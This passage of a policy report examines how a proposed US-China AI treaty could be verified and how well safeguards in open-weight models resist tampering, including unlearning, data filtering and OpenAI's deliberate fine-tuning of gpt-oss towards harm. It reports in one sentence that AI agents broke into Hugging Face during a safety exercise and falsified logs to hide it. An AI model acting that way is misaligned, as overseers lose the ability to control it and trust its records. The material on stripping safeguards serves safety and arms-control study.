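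A single breach of this size would probably not be a catastrophe, since the drafters set the ban below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 methods. But that margin would shrink if research continued. The drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, which would eventually make consumer computers a concern. The draft therefore also bans research on much more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites.

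### Access to data centres

The technical body would inspect declared facilities continuously. It could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. It could also use mechanisms in the chips once engineers have made these secure enough. If the body still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

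Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables and let the operator keep serving customers. Slow cables are close to a built-in safeguard, though someone would still have to check that they aren't replaced.

Military and intelligence data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. The drafters accept that other parties might think this unfair. This would also reduce physical access to the sites where a government would be most likely to hide a secret project.

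The drafters consider it much harder to check that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous work than that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously able to advance research towards superintelligence, so the draft does little about their use. But they also wrote that controls would have to cover inference once a model could automate much of AI research. Models have improved since then, so a treaty negotiated now might also need inspections of inference, which are more intrusive.

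### Researchers, whistleblowers and spies

To check the ban on research, American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who had worked in the restricted fields, and each scientist's own government could sit in. The officials would also track the scientists' employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, a manageable number. But they acknowledge that a small project might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and the interviews could easily miss it.

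Other clauses deal with secret projects. Each state may use its own satellites and other remote surveillance, and the others must not interfere with these or hide activities from them. Anyone who reports a violation would be protected from retaliation, with asylum for the whole family if they need it. The drafters considered paying informants but worried that this might look like rewarding people for betraying their countries.

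A state can also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, up to 20 a year in any one country. Once the Executive Council approves the request, the host has 24 hours to open the site. The limit is well above the three inspections a year that Khrushchev offered and the seven that Kennedy wanted. But the council decides by consensus, and the draft does not exclude the accused state from the decision, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. In 1958 the Soviet experts wanted a commission with a similar veto. Each country would still have its own intelligence and the permanent inspectors at declared facilities, so the veto matters mainly for undeclared sites, which are what the drafters designed challenge inspections for.

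### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues asked how states could verify compliance with a wider range of rules, including rules on testing. They described six largely independent methods, or layers, and thought each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What the inspecting side could learn | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | A record of what the chip has run, potentially the fullest view of all | Some features are common, but their use for verification poses unsolved problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
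| Taps on the network between chips | The data and programs that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but nobody has solved the analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | How hard the chips are working; to check what they are doing, trusted computers re-run part of the declared work | Needs suitable sensors, secure computers and tests for faked work |
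| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider knows and chooses to report | Usable soon, but depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | What staff say, including inconsistencies between them | Usable soon, but staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect, including unrelated secrets | Available now, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

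The technical layers could collect more information about the computing than the human ones, while disclosing less of it to inspectors. Baker and colleagues want the data analysed confidentially on devices that both sides have examined, so that an inspector might learn only whether the declared work matches the real work. Until such devices exist, the taps could expose a company's model to a foreign government. Interviews and whistleblowers require no new technology, but a person who knows about a hidden project may also know other secrets.

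The six layers probably provide fewer than six independent checks. The taps and sensors both need small computer clusters that neither side can tamper with, so a failure there would weaken both. Whistleblowers and interviews depend on the same workforce, so a government that can frighten its engineers into silence can defeat both.

Baker and colleagues also assume larger violations than MIRI does, and their six layers cover only large-scale work. By MIRI's assumptions about speed, 5,000 H100s running for three months would perform nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about 40 times what the MIRI draft would ban. The layers might suit a treaty that required companies to test their largest models, but would not be enough to enforce the MIRI draft.

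### The American and Chinese dialogue of 2026

Governments have agreed to much less than the draft agreements would require. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their late September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government used "AI".

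In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Eight days later, Asian and Pacific leaders began a summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet again. On the eve of the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

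Neither the channel nor the exchange provides any inspection. Through the channel, each government would learn only what the other chose to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. So even an honest government might have little to report at first. The same article cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in.

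An exchange of testing practices would show each side how the other tests its models, but not whether it had tested a particular model or what it found. The exchange would still help prepare for a treaty requiring such tests, because the parties to that treaty would have to agree on what counted as a test. Inspection would begin only if one side could run tests on the other's models or watch them being run.

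Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said in the VOA article that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. US chip policy is also moving away from the MIRI draft, which presumes that members may sell each other AI chips under monitoring. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Baker and colleagues argue that good verification could allow more sales, since the United States could then check how buyers used the chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. More sales would be an incentive for chipmakers, but the American government would have to value them above the lead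 it hopes to keep.

Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

### Limits on developers and limits on recipients

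Some of these obligations restrict developers, for example by banning large training runs or requiring tests before release. Others restrict how recipients, the people and governments that obtain a model somebody else trained, may use or alter it. A country may well be both, but a safeguard built into a shared model affects it only as a recipient. The safeguard has no effect on a state that trains another model, because that state decides what the new model can do.

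This suggests that a property of a shared model can ease only the limits on its recipients. Similarly, using low-enriched uranium reduced inspection at fuel factories, but inspectors still visited the enrichment halls.

Among the rules for developers, the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations is a clear test of whether safeguards can replace inspection. Even if every open-weight model refused all dangerous requests and nobody could remove this refusal, a state could still train a new model in secret. Other states would therefore need the chip register, the factory monitoring and the resident inspectors just as much.

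A violator might start from a shared model and train it further, which takes less computation than starting from nothing. If shared models resisted further training, negotiators could perhaps drop the lower ceiling of 10²³ operations, but they would keep the general ban and the inspections it needs. Access to good models might also make states less eager to train their own. In Coe and Vaynman's inequality, this raises S, the surplus from keeping the deal, and so lowers the minimum transparency. That benefit comes from sharing the model, so a safeguard contributes only if the supplier would not share without one.

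An agreement could naturally oblige recipients of a shared model not to retrain it to remove its safeguards. The MIRI draft has no such rule, and its drafters concede that nobody can stop people from using open-weight models that are already public. The draft also exempts groups of up to 16 H100s from registration. Anyone could lawfully use such a group to retrain gpt-oss-120B for a week, with up to one five-hundredth of the computing that first produced it. Reaching the ceiling of 10²³ operations without permission would be illegal, but it would take only about ten weeks on the same chips, and inspectors would be unlikely to notice.

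A safeguard could help here if removing it took more computing than unregistered chips can supply in a useful time. By the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day, so removing a safeguard that takes W operations to undo would last

W ÷ (1.4 × 10²¹) days

To last the 90 days between updates of the register, the safeguard would have to take an attacker about 1.2 × 10²³ operations to break, about one-fortieth of the computation used in the original training of gpt-oss-120B. Several groups working together would need less time if they could divide the work efficiently.

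Such a safeguard would help enforce a promise that other states could not otherwise check, but it would not replace any inspection in the MIRI draft, because nobody has proposed inspecting every office with a few AI chips. A safeguard would more clearly reduce inspection if a government offered its best model to other countries on condition that its inspectors could watch how they used it. If the model prevented the worst uses, the government might drop that condition.

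Some limits on recipients would need just as much inspection even with technical safeguards. The understanding between Trump and Xi concerns how an army uses AI, and an army could put the same model in a system that waits for an officer's approval or in one that does not. To check which it had done, the other side would have to see the weapons system and its procedures, which armed forces are especially reluctant to show.

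Even if a safeguard allows lighter inspection of recipients, someone must confirm that it works. If the supplier claims to have removed all texts on dangerous pathogens before training, the most direct check is to look at the training data. Lighter inspection of many recipients would therefore depend on close inspection of a few developers. The MIRI draft would already give inspectors access to training data for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

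## Safeguards built into open-weight models

Because a developer cannot control the copies of an open-weight model, any protection has to be in the model itself. Developers can train a finished model to withhold dangerous help, or they can filter dangerous subjects out of its training text. The first method is like denaturing, since the dangerous ingredient stays in the product and the producer tries to make it unusable. Filtering is more like low enrichment, because the product never contains much of the ingredient.

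### Safeguards added after training

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In the next stage, post-training, developers train it on a far smaller set of examples so that it answers questions helpfully and declines some of them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also check requests and replies with separate filters, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave those filters out.

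Refusal training teaches a model when to decline requests but doesn't remove what it knows about the subject. Some researchers have tried to go further with "unlearning" methods. One trains the model until dangerous text produces roughly random activity inside it, while its processing of other text stays the same. Another, circuit breaking, diverts the activity that dangerous text produces from its usual course. The model then gives poor answers on the subject. But Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that models are not organised in a way that lets anyone remove a single ability after pretraining.

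In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found evidence that these methods suppress knowledge without removing it. They applied circuit breaking to a model that knew something about biological threats, and its test scores on the subject fell. The safeguard quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on general encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology. That text could not have taught the model about biological threats, so the model must have kept the knowledge.

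Such safeguards have a poor record against deliberate attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews how many training steps they withstand, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands training on thousands of harmful examples or more, but in tests by other researchers, the best defences hold for only several hundred steps. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

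In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to replace these scattered tests with a common one. They took 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and exposed each to nine kinds of tampering, some malicious and some innocent. For each combination they searched through 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, some models complied with every request but had lost most of their ability, so they would have been little use to an attacker.

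The models received scores from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one form of tampering, including five versions with published defences. The most successful defence lowered the highest score by 0.12, but the defended model's score on a test of general ability had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any tampering. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as smaller ones.

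Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. One carefully tuned defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and mostly harmless training data, but it failed against the full-strength version. This may explain part of the gap that Casper and colleagues describe between developers' claims and outside tests, since a defence can work against the attack its designers planned for and fail against a stronger one.

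These scores measure whether a model will help and how convincing its answers are. They do not show that a model with 8 billion parameters could give anyone serious help with a weapon. Stephen Casper co-wrote all three studies (the review, the filtering experiments and the tampering tests), so they are not fully independent. However, the tampering tests cover many models and defences, and Hossain and colleagues have published the code so others can repeat them.

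Further training for harmless purposes also weakened the models' refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge letters might therefore unintentionally remove part of the model's safeguard. If an agreement required recipients to keep a safeguard intact, an inspector could not infer from damage to it that the recipient had cheated. Inspectors seldom face this problem with low-enriched uranium, because enriching it to 90 per cent takes deliberate effort.

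### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is so hard to remove, developers might do better to leave it out through data filtering, which means removing texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training data. The models differed only in how their data was filtered.

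Their filter had two stages. In the first, a language model picked out specialised terms from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects relevant to biological threats. After a second check, the list contained 6,178 terms, and a simple program flagged any document that contained at least two of them. In the second stage, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents judged whether each flagged document really concerned the subject. The program could reject most documents with very little computation, so the slower model had to read only the flagged ones.

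The "strong" filter used only the word list and removed every document it flagged. It removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set, or about 35 million documents, and 9.36 per cent of a smaller set of high-quality text used at the end of training. The "weak" filter treated the main set in the same way but applied both stages to the smaller set and removed 4.96 per cent of it.

In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98 per cent of those it should have flagged, but in the more varied of two test collections more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in much useful medical writing. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and expected better classifiers to reduce the loss of harmless documents.

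Building the filter and running both its stages on all the text added 0.83 per cent to the computing that training required. A developer could probably accept this increase even if the benefit were small.

The researchers measured the effect with a public set of questions on facts that are related to biological threats but not dangerous themselves. Models can often guess the right option from its wording, so the researchers discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which a model judged each option separately and could not compare them.

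| Model | Questions with shortcuts removed | Answers judged separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% | 58% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they judged each answer separately, and their scores on the general tests did not noticeably drop. On the multiple-choice questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. The unfiltered model had little knowledge itself, because the researchers had stopped spending on it once it answered half of the original questions correctly. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a model from acquiring a modest amount of knowledge, but it leaves open how well filtering works on a model that would otherwise become expert.

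Filtering proved most useful against tampering. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on scientific papers about the forbidden subjects for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The longest earlier test they knew of ran for 3,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, and the researchers estimated that these models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, presumably because the models had learned little of it.

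### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions on biological threats, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. When given the summary, the filtered models answered well, as the unfiltered one did. Models that also had circuit breaking did badly even with the summary, so the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied text.

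How much this matters depends on how much a model helps a person who already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to find the paper could read it without a model, so the extra help may be small. A model might still explain a difficult paper to a beginner. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers on the web, and Casper and colleagues think that models lacking knowledge of a subject may likewise be worse at searching for answers about it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

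Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. When other researchers removed abusive or otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for harms that depend on knowledge but not for those that depend on inclination. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory procedure, and those facts come from relatively few documents. It needs no special facts to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request, and can pick up these habits from almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, an agreement could use filtering to keep weapons knowledge out of shared models, but not to make those models behave well.

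Even for knowledge, the results of filtering training data vary. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole field of science or engineering gives lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic does not. A plausible reason is that a model can work out much of a narrow topic from what it knows of the surrounding field. They also cite tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering had little effect. They think success may depend on details that developers rarely publish, such as how much text they removed.

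*Deep Ignorance* also tested teaching models false information about biological threats as a defence. This barely improved on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the forbidden subject. The paper suggests that the false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. Teaching models false information may therefore be harder to control than leaving knowledge out.

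### How much warning time filtering gives

The 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens can be turned into warning time. The following is arithmetic from published figures, and nobody has measured it as a warning time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

One H100 chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in just under nine hours. Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training.

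The researchers' own measurements also give an estimate of between eight and nine hours. Their training runs used about 8.3 operations where the rule of thumb gives six, but their H100s were also faster than the figure above, at 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the differences nearly cancel. In practice, each attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, which are similar chips with more memory. That is 34 chip-hours, about four times the estimate, probably because the researchers had no particular reason to hurry. On either figure, one person with rented chips could carry out the attack over a weekend.

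This is the effort tested, and the filtered models were still resistant when the tests ended. Recovering the missing knowledge may take more, though nobody knows how much. An attacker would never need more compute than it takes to train an equivalent model from scratch, which for these models was about 3.1 × 10²² operations. At the chip speed assumed in the draft MIRI treaty, the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unregistered could do this in about three weeks. An attacker could therefore get around even a perfect safeguard on a model this small within the 90 days between updates of the treaty's chip register.

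Tampering with larger models could take more computing. The tampering in *Deep Ignorance* used about one two-thousandth of the computing originally used to train the model. If the same share applied to gpt-oss-120B, tampering would take 16 H100s about two days, still far short of 90 days. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a small model to a much larger one of a different design.

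O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens "is not a very large amount" of further training, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They place more hope in the difficulty of getting suitable text. The question set they used, with its accompanying papers and related material, cost its makers more than $200,000, although the subjects were fairly harmless. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble and would require expert help. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how far the need for data would hold attackers back, and note that the computing for an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

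How much protection data filtering gives probably depends on who the attacker is. A lone amateur may have no way to tell good papers from bad ones. A government with a weapons laboratory employs people who wrote such papers, and could easily afford to restore what the filter removed. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation found the same difference between thieves and states. An expert government would also gain less from the model, since its own staff already know most of the removed material. States with plenty of chips and few specialists might gain the most, and the missing data could delay them by weeks or months.

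None of these delays is close to the one to three years that scientists estimated in 1946 for undoing a denaturant, because retraining a model requires no separation plant, only chips that many companies own and others rent out by the hour. An attack at this scale also would not stand out from ordinary commercial work, so negotiators could count the delay as an inconvenience to the violator but not as warning time.

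### Results from 2026

More recently, Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering works better as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to be dangerous in any field, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents on medicine from the training data with removing only the medical words and phrases within documents.

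Removing medical phrases from the training data and removing whole medical documents both became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without the phrases predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. For the model trained without the documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The phrase-filtered model scored near chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. It did slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and not noticeably worse in other fields.

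Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical articles until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered ones. The largest model filtered by phrase needed 13 times as many tokens as a model with a post-training unlearning safeguard, while models filtered by whole document needed only 1.5 times as many. Larger filtered models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but an attacker needed a smaller share of the original training compute to restore their knowledge. That share matters more than the gap for warning time, so this trend toward a smaller share is unfavorable.

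Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical phrases filtered out learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary ones. This is evidence against some people's worry that a model ignorant of a subject will not recognise dangerous questions about it, and so will not learn to refuse them. Models trained with whole documents removed did worse, and began to refuse unrelated questions nearly as often as medical ones. A developer who wants to combine filtering with refusal training may therefore have to filter more precisely than *Deep Ignorance* did.

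In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi reported a more sobering figure. They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on text from which they had removed the most medical documents, a fifth of the total. The largest filtered model then had to train on about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. By the rule of thumb used above, one H100 could do that training in less than two seconds.

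Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on filtering by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every fifty ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens of further training to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general abilities hardly suffered. This multiple grew with model size and was three in the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010 per cent of the largest model's pretraining data, and takes the chip about half a minute to process. Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small in absolute terms.

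The 100,000-token figure is hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The figures probably differ in part because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style without learning many facts, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested models with factual questions. In the DETER experiments, the models with the extra training remained worse at answering medical questions than those with filtering alone, even after they had caught up at predicting text. The models also differed in size and subject. Still, an inspector certifying a filtered model would get very different warning times depending on which test the parties had chosen, and a supplier would have an obvious reason to prefer the test that made its model look more resistant.

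Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. When the study began, developers had adopted this safeguard, but it was still unknown how well it withstands tampering and whether it holds up better in larger models.

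Filtering is much harder to apply to computer security, because defenders must know how attackers break in and both learn from the same manuals, bug reports and program code. For this reason, Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking as an open question for filtering, and none of these experiments tried it. Removing everything useful to an attacker would probably leave a model that wrote poor software and could not find its own mistakes, and few countries would want to share or receive it. Phrase filtering might do less damage, but Rathi and Radford's models lost a little biology knowledge along with the medical knowledge, and attack and defence are more closely related than biology and medicine. Until someone shows otherwise, a model with useful programming skills will have to depend on refusals, which have a poor record against tampering.

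### Other models without the safeguard

A recipient who wants dangerous help does not have to break the safeguard if another model can give the same help. The delay that a safeguard provides is therefore the shorter of two times:

delay = min(time to undo the safeguard, time until an equally able model without it is available)

If a strong unfiltered model is already on the internet, safeguards in other models do not delay misuse, however well they work. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy would have avoided this problem by giving one authority all the uranium, but no one has a similar monopoly on AI models. A single company that publishes a strong unfiltered model can undo the effect of everyone else's filtering, and its government may not belong to the agreement.

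How long the delay can last depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months, based on research from 2024 and 2025. Hossain and colleagues describe it as only several months, and cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months on benchmarks. The wide range suggests that the gap varies with the test and the period, and these estimates are old for this field. They also compare general ability, and a model that matches last year's leader in mathematics may still lag in virology, particularly if its developers took little interest in biology.

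Suppose a government filtered dangerous biology out of the world's best closed model and offered the model to its allies. On these estimates, an open model of similar ability might appear within about a year. If nobody had filtered that model, the allies could use it instead, so even a filter that took ten years to defeat would delay their access to the dangerous material by a year at most. Current filters may last only days, which is usually less time than it takes for a similar open model to appear. Better filtering could therefore still add a good deal of delay before the availability of other models set the limit.

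An agreement could extend the benefit by requiring all developers to filter their training data. Inspectors would then have to check the data of every developer able to build a strong open model, including those unwilling to share anything with the inspecting states. Developers in countries outside the agreement could still release unfiltered models.

Timing matters too, because nobody can recall a model after publication. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120B was being downloaded more than three million times a month. If a model with a dangerous ability is published without filtering, filtering later models for that ability protects only against people who want a better model than the one they already have. A rule requiring filtering could cover every model capable of the harm only if it took effect before such a release. Casper and colleagues think open-weight models could soon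 reach the danger thresholds that leading companies have set for their own closed models, which would leave negotiators little time to agree on a rule.

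## Checking a model's safeguards before release

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so any check on its safeguards has to come before release. With a closed model, a government can still act after release. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). The government lifted the curbs a few weeks later, after Anthropic added safeguards. Such an order would not work on weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

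OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published with the two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, that attackers could retrain them. The company therefore retrained the models itself before releasing them.

### Why OpenAI trained its own model towards harm

Earlier developers of open-weight models estimated the danger by counting how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI objected that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. To find out how dangerous an altered version could become, they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in computer security. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

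OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the "High" level in its internal rules, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The rules also cover a model's ability to improve AI systems, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was far from the threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

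The gpt-oss test assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of that. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty leaves unregistered would need about three and a half years to supply 500,000 hours, so the assumed attacker is much stronger than one who stays under the draft's registration limit. The test does not cover a government that can train its own models, but such a government has little need for gpt-oss.

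### What the altered model could do

Because further training cut the model's refusals to almost none without harming its general abilities, OpenAI could not argue that refusal training made the release safe. It argued instead that the model would not reach the High capability level even without refusals. Checking this claim is closer to measuring uranium's enrichment than to testing a denaturant, because it measures what the model can do without the safeguard.

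The answer in biology depended on the test. The paper and the model card compare the altered model with human experts.

| Test | Human experts | Altered gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Virology problems | 40% on average | Above the average |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
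| Faults in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the median |
| Faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% for a strong expert | Below that level |

The released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, so testing only that version would have missed this ability. The researchers gave most weight to the altered model's weakness in finding faults in laboratory procedures, a task that a novice working alone would also find hard.

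OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below the High level, outperformed the altered gpt-oss on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues also compared the altered gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and on most biology tests at least one of them already came close to it. The researchers had not retrained these three models towards harm, so they probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them.

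Two of the three models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing. Before then, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, had found the altered gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek R1. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons and found the two newer models about as good as the altered gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like a larger advance.

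All three models are Chinese. If the United States and China both judged a release by how much it added to existing models, each country's latest release would make the other's next one easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release standing out. An agreement would therefore need a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

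In computer security, the extra training made little difference. The researchers tested the altered model on contests in which players break into deliberately weak programs. On the professional-level contests, it improved slightly, within the margin of error, and still scored below o3. No model completed any exercise in a simulated company network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

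Such findings go out of date quickly. Less than a year later, OpenAI was advertising GPT-5.6's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and the American government asked the company to delay the model's launch because of concerns about misuse of powerful AI. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What filtering the training data achieved

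OpenAI had also removed hazardous text, especially on biological weapons, from gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of halving the biology datasets, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well.

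Researchers who compared two models concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains, although an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is limited evidence against data filtering. A model trained on half the articles on a subject can still learn most of the subject, whereas the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed almost every relevant document. The two models may also have differed in other ways.

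The experiment also does not show how well the removal of hazardous text worked, because the researchers did not test that step separately. They say that putting the removed documents back, among other changes, might have made their altered model more capable. An attacker who wanted to defeat the filter would start by doing this, so the worst-case tests left out the most direct attack on this safeguard.

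### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the data and some earlier results, and held a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

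METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account. The review prompted useful changes. METR had asked for further checks on the test of faults in published procedures because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert level. An earlier version of the test turned out to overstate the models' scores, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

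OpenAI limited METR's review of gpt-oss to suggestions the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish it. The test transcripts METR initially received came from an altered o4-mini, not from gpt-oss. SecureBio had more direct access and ran its own tests on an altered version of gpt-oss.

METR also asked what results would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI answered that it makes an overall judgement from many kinds of evidence. It later said that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or the reasons for them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had run the tests, but not whether the results should have stopped the release.

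METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, though it says it did not change its conclusions. The cut was small, but a foreign government that depended on the review would want to know about such differences.

### Testing since gpt-oss

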